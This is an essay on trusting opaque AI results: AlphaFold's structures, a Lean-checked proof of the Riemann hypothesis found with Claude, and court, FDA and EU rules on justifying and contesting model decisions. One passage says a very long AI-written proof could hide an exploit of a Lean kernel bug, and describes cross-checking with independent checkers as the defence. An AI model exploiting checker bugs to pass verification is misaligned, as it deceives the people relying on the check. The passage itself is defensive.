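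Two of the most famous results obtained with AI, AlphaFold's protein structures and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, came without an explanation that anyone could follow. There are good reasons to believe both, but of very different kinds.

### AlphaFold's blind tests and confidence scores

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment is slow and expensive. According to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, the main public database held only about 170,000 structures in 2020. AlphaFold was trained on structures like these. It also compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species. Two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein.

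The best evidence for AlphaFold's predictions comes from a contest that biologists hold every two years. Laboratories provide the sequences of proteins whose shapes they have determined but not yet published, competitors predict the shapes, and judges compare the predictions with the experimental results. This is much like a held-out test, and nobody can train on the unpublished answers. Beisbart recounts that AlphaFold won in 2018 and that its successor, AlphaFold 2, astonished biologists in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median score that year was about 92 out of 100, and the organisers regard a score of around 90 as comparable to an experimental result. But the contest can include only proteins whose shapes a laboratory has been able to determine, and these are not a random sample of the 200 million proteins whose shapes AlphaFold has since predicted.

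AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how accurately the model has placed it relative to its neighbours. When biologists compare these scores with known structures, high scores usually go with accurate positions, so they can rely on the high-scoring parts of a prediction and ignore the low-scoring ones. A separate estimate covers how accurately the parts are placed relative to each other. If a protein has two rigid parts joined by a flexible link, every amino acid in both parts may score above 90 while the angle between them is very uncertain.

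AlphaFold's confident predictions can still be wrong. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its structures with experimental maps and found that many matched closely, but some predicted with very high confidence were distorted or had parts at the wrong angle. Some proteins have no fixed shape or switch between several, but AlphaFold normally predicts only one. A low confidence score often marks a region with no fixed shape, though it can also mean that the model had too little information. AlphaFold is also unreliable about mutations, and may predict nearly the same shape for a protein even when a mutation prevents it from folding properly.

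### Is an untested structure scientific knowledge?

*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* presents three claims that look plausible separately but can't all be true, given that nobody knows the principle behind AlphaFold's predictions:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is not scientific knowledge unless it follows from theories, laws or mechanisms that are.
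3. Scientific knowledge can't be "strongly opaque", meaning that no human knows the relevant theory or has any way to find out what it is.

Halley's comet illustrates the second claim. Astronomers already know that it will return in 2061 because the prediction follows from the laws of motion. No comparable theory supports AlphaFold's predicted structures. The paper keeps the first two claims but rejects the third. It draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who thinks that whether science knows something depends on the role it plays in science, not on what is in any individual's mind. If so, AlphaFold may have found a principle of protein folding that science knows even though no individual scientist knows it.

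The second claim seems easier to give up. The paper defends it by comparing AlphaFold to a lottery. Someone who holds one of a million tickets knows the odds but doesn't know that their own ticket will lose. Likewise, a biologist may know how often AlphaFold is right without knowing that it is right this time. But experimental structures sometimes contain mistakes too, so by the same reasoning biologists wouldn't know those either. Even if the lottery argument shows that knowledge requires more than good odds, the ticket holder has good reason to believe that the ticket will probably lose. A biologist can have equally good reason to believe a structure with a high confidence score.

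Scientists mostly behave this way. In drug research, for example, they design molecules to fit a predicted structure without first testing the structure, and then test the molecules in a laboratory. A molecule that binds where they intended also supports the predicted shape of the binding site.

Whether AlphaFold has solved the protein-folding problem depends on whether the problem is only to predict proteins' shapes or also to explain them. The Nobel Committee said in 2024 that AlphaFold's developers had solved "a 50-year-old problem: predicting proteins' complex structures", which is fair for a large class of proteins. But biologists also want to know how a sequence of amino acids determines a shape, and they still have no general principle that explains it. A chemist who needs the shape of a binding site can work without such a principle, but a biologist who wants to know why some proteins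 misfold and cause disease probably needs one.

### What a proof checker does

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all the function's "non-trivial" zeros lie on a single line. These are the places where the function equals zero, apart from some easily described exceptions. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this would put the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

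Computers had already checked more than ten trillion zeros, and every one was on the line. Mathematicians didn't accept this as proof. The checked zeros were the lowest ones, not a random sample, and patterns in the primes have misled people before. One standard formula overestimates the number of primes below x for every x that anyone has checked, yet John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low.

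On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that it came with no human-readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

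In a formal proof, as Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it, someone or something has checked every step against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Each step is small enough for a simple program to check. For example:

1. If 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even. (Already proved.)
2. 12 is divisible by 4. (Already proved.)
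3. Therefore 12 is even. (From lines 1 and 2.)

The checker accepts line 3 because line 1 has the form "if A, then B", line 2 is A and line 3 is B. It doesn't use the meaning of "even". If line 3 were "Therefore 12 is prime", the checker would reject it, no matter who wrote the proof or how persuasive the surrounding text was.

*The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows that Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of any missing proof, even for a false statement. But Lean can list every assumption a theorem depends on, and a "sorry" appears in that list.

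### Four questions about a proof in Lean

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask about a proof of this kind in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof met all four criteria within about a day. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

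A proof checker can't detect that a formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means. Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, well before Alpöge's proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that put it there.

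One check is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean processes every file without an error. This can take a lot of memory. When Anthropic sent Buzzard 13 million lines of code that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for them until the company lent him a much larger machine. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof.

Code can prove something other than the intended statement. Someone could redefine a term so that a theorem looks right but is actually trivial, or the code could prove less than the accompanying paper claims. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. To rule out such problems, community members isolated Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis and used two independent tools to confirm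 that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

*Does the proof exploit a bug in the checker?* A small program called the kernel checks every Lean proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says people found a spate of bugs in the kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner hasn't seen an AI agent exploit one without being asked to, but a proof of 17 million lines could hide such an exploit. The community therefore ran several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

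Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, published details of their own checks. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard assumptions, which rules out a hidden "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Rubinstein also published the scripts so others can repeat the work.

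On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines with identical theorems. At 50 lines a page, the original would fill 340,000 pages and the new version about 1,500. Rubinstein reports that the new version passed six checkers. It adds only a little to the evidence that the hypothesis is true, because one valid proof is enough, but mathematicians might be able to study it.

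The checkers examined every step of Claude's proof rather than relying on statistics. They didn't have to estimate how often Claude makes mistakes, assume that this problem resembled earlier ones, or understand how Claude found the argument. This works only because mathematicians agree on which steps are valid, and there is no agreed set of valid steps for reading a lung scan.

### Must a proof be intelligible?

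De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think a proof can properly justify belief only if mathematicians can grasp its ideas and share them, as they have historically been able to do. Mathematicians often trust one another's results in practice, but a sceptic can in principle check an ordinary proof without taking anyone's word for it. That is no longer possible if nobody can follow the argument.

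The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises a similar worry in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He says he believes results checked in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". By the strictest standard, he doesn't know they are true until he has studied them himself.

Some of the best arguments on the other side come from Duede's earlier work. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) discusses the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them, which took over a month. Thomas Tymoczko argued that this made the theorem an experimental finding, because believing it meant assuming that carefully written programs are reliable.

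The philosopher Tyler Burge disagreed, and compared the computer to memory. A mathematician halfway through a long proof remembers having proved an earlier step and carries on. The proof rests on that earlier reasoning, and the mathematician doesn't add a premise about how reliable memory is. Appel and Haken's program likewise carried out their reasoning for them, in a way they understood exactly.

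Duede and Davey accept this and extend it to AI. Suppose a neural network had never been wrong about whether a map needs more than four colours, and it approved all 1,834 cases. That would be strong evidence, but only of the kind a good track record provides, because nobody would know how the network reached its answers. If an opaque model instead writes a formal proof, people who understand the program that checks it can know the theorem by reasoning alone, even if they don't understand the model and can't read the proof.

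The 2026 bugs make it harder to separate trust in the checker from ordinary evidence about instruments. Duede and Davey say that people may rely on such a program as long as they have no reason to think it unreliable. Bugs in the kernel give them a reason, and the Lean community responded by comparing the kernel with others, much as physicists do with a suspect detector. Tymoczko is therefore more right than Duede and Davey allow, but this affects what kind of knowledge people have much more than whether they have it.

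A result can also be intelligible and still be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, another mathematician had already spent months on the draft. Readers using AI models found problems in it and alerted Vakil within a few hours.

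De Toffoli and Duede admit that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. Their argument is a convincing account of what mathematicians want from a proof, but it isn't a convincing reason to doubt the Riemann hypothesis. A lone sceptic can download the proof files and run a checker, whereas most people can't check a long human proof outside their field.

Mathematicians can do a lot with a result they know to be true but don't understand. In 1976, Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that he could prove correct only by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof covers the part of the hypothesis that Miller's argument needs, so the argument no longer depends on an assumption, whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis is true.

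But a theorem's proof often matters more than the theorem, because mathematicians can use its ideas to solve other problems. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", and cites Terence Tao's view that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on digesting proofs. Rubinstein has started to digest this proof in a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide is a working draft that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others and doesn't yet prove any of them outright. An intelligible proof may well follow the formal one, but for now people know that the hypothesis is true without fully understanding why.

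### Is opacity what prevents understanding?

Scientists want to understand the world, and following a model's calculation isn't enough for that, because the model may not work the way the world does. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to such understanding is "link uncertainty" rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it represents.

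One of Sullivan's examples is a model that anyone can follow. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know how neighbourhoods become segregated. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin when fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated, even though a coin could be in the minority without being moved. The model shows how mild preferences could produce segregation, but not that they did so in any city, since discrimination by landlords and banks might be the whole explanation. Sullivan says that the model began to explain real segregation only years later, when researchers found some evidence that people's preferences contribute to it.

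Evidence about people connected the model to cities. Knowing which coin moved when, or which programming language someone had used to rewrite the model, would have added nothing. Sullivan makes the same point with two programs for computing factorials (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). They store and combine the numbers differently but always give the same answers, so a climate scientist who needs factorials can ignore the difference.

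Sullivan applies this to Deep Patient, a neural network trained on the records of about 700,000 patients to predict 78 conditions, including schizophrenia. The network's success shows that schizophrenia can be predicted from medical records, but not why particular entries are associated with the disease. Sullivan attributes this gap mainly to a lack of evidence about the disease.

Sullivan may underestimate how much opacity contributes to the gap, because opacity can stop researchers from finding the evidence whose absence she blames. Researchers could look for evidence about Schelling's rule because they knew the rule. With Deep Patient, they have to find out which entries matter before they can investigate whether those entries are related to the causes of schizophrenia. Sullivan accepts that a complete black box, of which people know only the inputs and outputs, would give little understanding.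 She thinks that knowledge of the training process and methods such as saliency maps reveal enough, but tests of those methods give less reason for confidence than she assumes.

### Two models that are always right

Oh and Jin argue that even if a future method solved that problem and gave a perfectly faithful explanation of a model that was never wrong, the explanation wouldn't show how the world works.

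A simple invented case shows why. A botanist counts the flowers on a plant each summer:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

Model A adds the whole numbers from 1 up to the year, so for year 4 it computes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. Model B multiplies the year by the next number and halves the result, so it computes (4 × 5) / 2 = 10. Both models give the same answer for every year, and we can suppose that the plant always matches it.

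The plant might grow in either of two ways. Its old stems might survive each winter and flower again, while the plant adds one new stem for each year of its age. In year 4, it would then have six old flowering stems and four new ones. Or it might die back completely each winter and, in year 4, produce 4 × 5 = 20 new buds, half of which open. Model A resembles the first process and model B the second.

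Suppose two botanists have equally accurate models, A and B, and equally faithful explanations of them. The first learns that model A keeps a running total and concludes that the plant keeps its old stems. The second concludes from model B that the plant starts again every year. At least one of them is wrong. If the first is right, it is by luck, because neither the model's accuracy nor the explanation's faithfulness favoured that conclusion over the other.

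This is another form of the two-worlds argument about unlabelled scans. Accuracy depends only on whether the model's answers match the plant's flowers, and faithfulness only on whether the explanation matches the model. Neither depends on what happens inside the plant, so improving them can't show whether it needs its old stems or starts afresh. The botanist could find out by cutting the plant to the ground after the fourth summer. It would have only five flowers the next year if it needs its old stems, and 15 if it doesn't.

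The evidence doesn't favour either process unless the botanist has some further reason to think that trained models tend to resemble what they predict. No evidence rules out all possibility of error, but it can still favour one process over the other, and asking for that much is reasonable.

Another reply is to build the right structure into the model. The botanist could forbid the model to multiply, so that it has to keep a running total. Its explanation might then describe the plant correctly, but only because the botanist had already assumed the plant worked that way. Oh and Jin add that such a constraint applies only at the level of detail the modeller specifies. It might force the model to add up stems, but not to reproduce the chemistry by which the plant grows them.

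They also discuss a less artificial case. Suppose hospitals everywhere tend to position sick and healthy patients differently for chest X-rays. A network that detects the disease and one that detects the position would then give the same answers in every hospital, so testing them on more hospitals would not tell them apart. A sick patient positioned the way healthy patients usually are would reveal the difference. But researchers would have to arrange such a case, for example by using a ward that positions everyone the same way, and they would do so only if they already suspected that position mattered.

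Oh and Jin accept that a prediction can be justified without being understood, so a doctor may reasonably believe the predictions of a network that has proved accurate in similar hospitals. Their argument applies only when someone treats an explanation of the network as an explanation of the disease.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape partly by using the sequences of the protein's evolutionary relatives to work out which amino acids touch. Those sequences play no part when a protein folds in a cell, so at least part of AlphaFold's method must differ from the way the protein folds. If people one day work out the principle encoded in AlphaFold's weights, they may learn a good deal about how evolution leaves traces of a protein's shape in its sequence. To learn how proteins fold, they will still have to experiment on proteins, for instance by changing one amino acid at a time and measuring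 how fast the chain folds.

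## What courts and regulators accept as justification

Drug regulators, judges and banks usually have to decide soon, on whatever evidence there is, and a wrong decision may hurt someone. They usually can't keep experimenting as a biologist studying protein folding can. Some have rules, or draft rules, about what justification they will accept when nobody can follow how a model works.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes justifying a model from making a decision contestable, which makes these rules easier to compare. Justifying a model, in the paper's sense, means showing that it is defensible to use it on a whole population, partly by showing that it is reliable. Experts produce this evidence, and the developers and the institution are responsible for supplying it. Making a decision contestable means giving one person, usually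 a layperson, information they can use to demand a review. Justifying a model doesn't guarantee that its decisions are contestable. If a bank shows that its model is right about 95% of applicants, a rejected applicant still can't tell whether she is one of the other 5%.

### How the FDA assesses a model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. In January 2025 it published a draft guide, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guide doesn't cover the use of AI to discover drugs. It was still a draft in September 2026, according to Vaibhavi M.'s *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on AI Model Credibility* (2026), and even a final version would only make recommendations. The law firm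 Sterne Kessler notes that the FDA also issued a separate draft in January 2025 for medical devices that contain AI.

The framework for drugs has seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence the company will use alongside it.
3. Assess the risk that the model's output will lead to a harmful decision.
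4. Plan how to show that the output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this use.

The risk in step 3 depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials spent 24 hours in hospital after taking it. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home instead. The risk is high because the decision would rely on the model alone and a mistake could kill someone. In the second, a model checks photographs of vials of Drug B to see whether each contains the right volume. A wrong volume would also be serious, but the manufacturer measures a sample from every batch by other means, so the FDA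 rates the risk as medium.

The FDA expects more evidence in step 4 when the risk is higher. A company may have to describe the model, its training data and how people labelled the data. It should test the model on independent data that resemble the cases the model will be used for, and report the results with confidence intervals. If people will work with the model, the company should also test how well they perform when using it. Much of this is documented held-out testing, and the rest resembles Durán's reliability indicators.

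The FDA acknowledges that it may be hard to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, so it asks for details of how the company developed the model rather than an explanation of each output. The company must therefore provide evidence that the predictions are right. The framework doesn't give a participant in the Drug A trial any reasons to dispute being classed as low-risk, although separate rules on consent protect participants in other ways.

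The draft has no special procedure for predictions that nobody can test, but step 7 covers what a company can do if its evidence falls short. Suppose the model would have classed 300 participants in the earlier trials as low-risk, and none of them had the reaction. As with the braking system that never failed in 1,000 trials, this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/300, or 1%. That may be too high for a reaction that can kill. The company then has five options:

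- It can make the decision depend less on the model, for example by also requiring a doctor to judge that the participant is at low risk.
- It can test the model more rigorously or develop it with more data.
- It can add safeguards, such as sending participants home with a heart monitor.
- It can try a different kind of model.
- It can narrow the proposed use or give it up.

A heart monitor makes a wrong prediction less dangerous without making the prediction more likely to be right. Monitoring is a sensible way to handle an untestable prediction, but the philosophical debate tends to overlook it because it concerns what people should do rather than what they should believe. Unlike the monitor, the doctor's judgement can add evidence about the participant, though it adds much less if the doctor sees the model's answer first and goes along with it.

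### A proposed rule for American courts

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, expert testimony in American federal courts must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. If an expert uses AI to reach an opinion, the judge can ask whether the AI is reliable. But a party might present the AI's output through a witness who merely "pressed the button" (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) gives law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT had concluded that the defendant committed the crime, and reports that no current rule squarely prevents such testimony.

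The committee that drafts changes to these rules tried to close the gap with a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. The draft would apply the same four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person.

The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline, of which three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters found the wording too broad. The legal group WLF (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, it covers any computer printout. Some worried that the rule would encourage lawyers to present AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor who advised the committee, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive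 Votes*.

The Justice Department argued that the problem had not yet appeared in court and said it would rather have no rule. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said defenders were already seeing such evidence. Owens distinguished software that copies a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from software that searches the copy and infers the owner's main contacts. The second kind does work an expert would normally do. The defenders seem to be right on this point, because the lack of a rule matters most to a defendant who can't afford an expert to challenge the software.

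In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to refer to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines. The party offering the evidence would have to give notice and normally provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

According to the notes to the revised draft, if nobody can explain how a black-box system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party hasn't shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. Scorzato would presumably object that the error rate rests on assumptions that nobody can assess without some understanding of the model.

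The notes partly address that worry by telling judges to ask whether the tests resemble the case at hand. Suppose a face-recognition program is 99% accurate on passport photographs, and the prosecution uses it to identify a man in dark, blurred footage from a car park. The 99% figure is of little use in judging whether that match is correct. The defence could argue this without knowing the program's weights, as long as it knew what the tests had involved. The notes also suggest asking whether independent evaluators have had access to the system and whether the other side has enough information about how and why it works.

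The revised rule would require evidence that an output is right and give the other side a way to dispute it. The dispute would mostly be about the tests, though, because a lawyer can't cross-examine a program about its reasons. The notes suggest warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Bellin would instead use hearsay law, which limits what witnesses may repeat from people who aren't in court. The committee thought hearsay law probably wouldn't apply, since its remedy is cross-examination.

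Unlike a scientist, a court can also decide a case as if the prediction didn't exist. Suppose a program estimates whether a woman who died without updating her will would have left her house to her daughter. Nobody can check the estimate directly, and it is hard to think of a substitute test that would be close enough. To use the estimate, the daughter would have to show that the program is more likely than not reliable. If she failed, the judge would exclude it and the court would rely on letters and witnesses.

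Rule 707 is not in force. The committee decided in May 2026 not to publish the revised draft for comment. The committee above it sent the proposal back for further study in June, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes plans for an October symposium on whether the rule was needed. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the rule took effect, it wouldn't cover risk scores that judges use when setting bail or passing sentence, because the Federal Rules of Evidence mostly don't apply to those decisions.

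### Explanations under European law

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had judged her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated check. She asked the agency how it had reached this result, and the dispute eventually went to the EU's Court of Justice as case C-203/22.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, since the regulation mentions an explanation only in its non-binding preamble. On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that it does. The agency had to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's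 data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough.

A company can't avoid this duty just by calling its method a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

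The words "actually applied" matter because a post-hoc explanation can misstate how the model produced a score. The Court's suggestion is safer because the agency can check it by running the model again. But the right to an explanation doesn't by itself require the agency to show that its scores predict who will pay their bills. The right is meant to let people challenge decisions, which the GDPR separately entitles them to do.

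Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to explanation. It covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending. People significantly affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if they think the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, Article 86 also applies when a person makes the final decision with a model's help. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

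Other articles of the Act require developers to make high-risk systems appropriately accurate, so the Act as a whole requires both evidence of reliability and reasons that people can dispute. The developer has to establish the accuracy, but the employer or bank has to give the explanation, even though it may know little about how the model works.

Under the Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that would postpone the requirements for the systems Article 86 covers until December 2027 at the latest. The amendments would not change the date for Article 86 itself, but they would postpone the article that defines a high-risk system, so it is doubtful whether people could use the right before then.

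### What someone needs to contest a decision

The Court's suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, but Huang and Grote doubt that one such explanation is usually enough to contest a decision. In their example, a hiring model rejects an applicant named Kenji. It would have accepted him if he had another year's experience, and it would also have accepted him if he were white. The first fact helps him prepare for his next application, but only the second gives him grounds to challenge the rejection. An employer that wants to avoid trouble can tell him only the first.

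Checking one characteristic at a time can also miss discrimination. Suppose a nonwhite woman scores 55 and needs 60, and the model adds three points for being white and three for being a man. Changing either characteristic alone would give her 58, so neither seems to have caused the rejection, but changing both would give her 61. With three suspect characteristics there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

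Some mistakes are easier to find without a counterfactual. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose mortgage application fails because the bank has the wrong figure for her debts or income. An explanation would reveal this only if it happened to include the ratio between the two. The bank could more simply show her its records and ask whether they are correct. The GDPR already entitles people to a copy of their data, which may be more useful to someone in Aisha's position than any explanation of the model.

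Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a caseworker who knows the law and the subject. The number is limited because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. A caseworker might think of a question that the applicant wouldn't, such as whether a personality test had in effect screened out people with bipolar disorder. This seems much more likely to work than sending everyone a single explanation, but it would be expensive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is acceptable.

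The expense may be easier to defend when nobody can check the prediction. If a bank rejects Aisha because it expects her to default, it never finds out whether she would have repaid the loan, and its records of past borrowers may not be a good guide to the people it turned away. Aisha can still show that the bank had the wrong figure for her income, or that the model used something the law forbids. Huang and Grote say the information only has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review.

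A successful challenge doesn't show that the prediction was false, though. In another of their examples, a model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets are often low in iron. Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the model's pattern doesn't fit him and he has a good reason to ask for a review. But thalassaemia can also cause anaemia and fatigue, so a doctor who reviews the case might reject the model's reason and still agree that Yaojun is at high risk.
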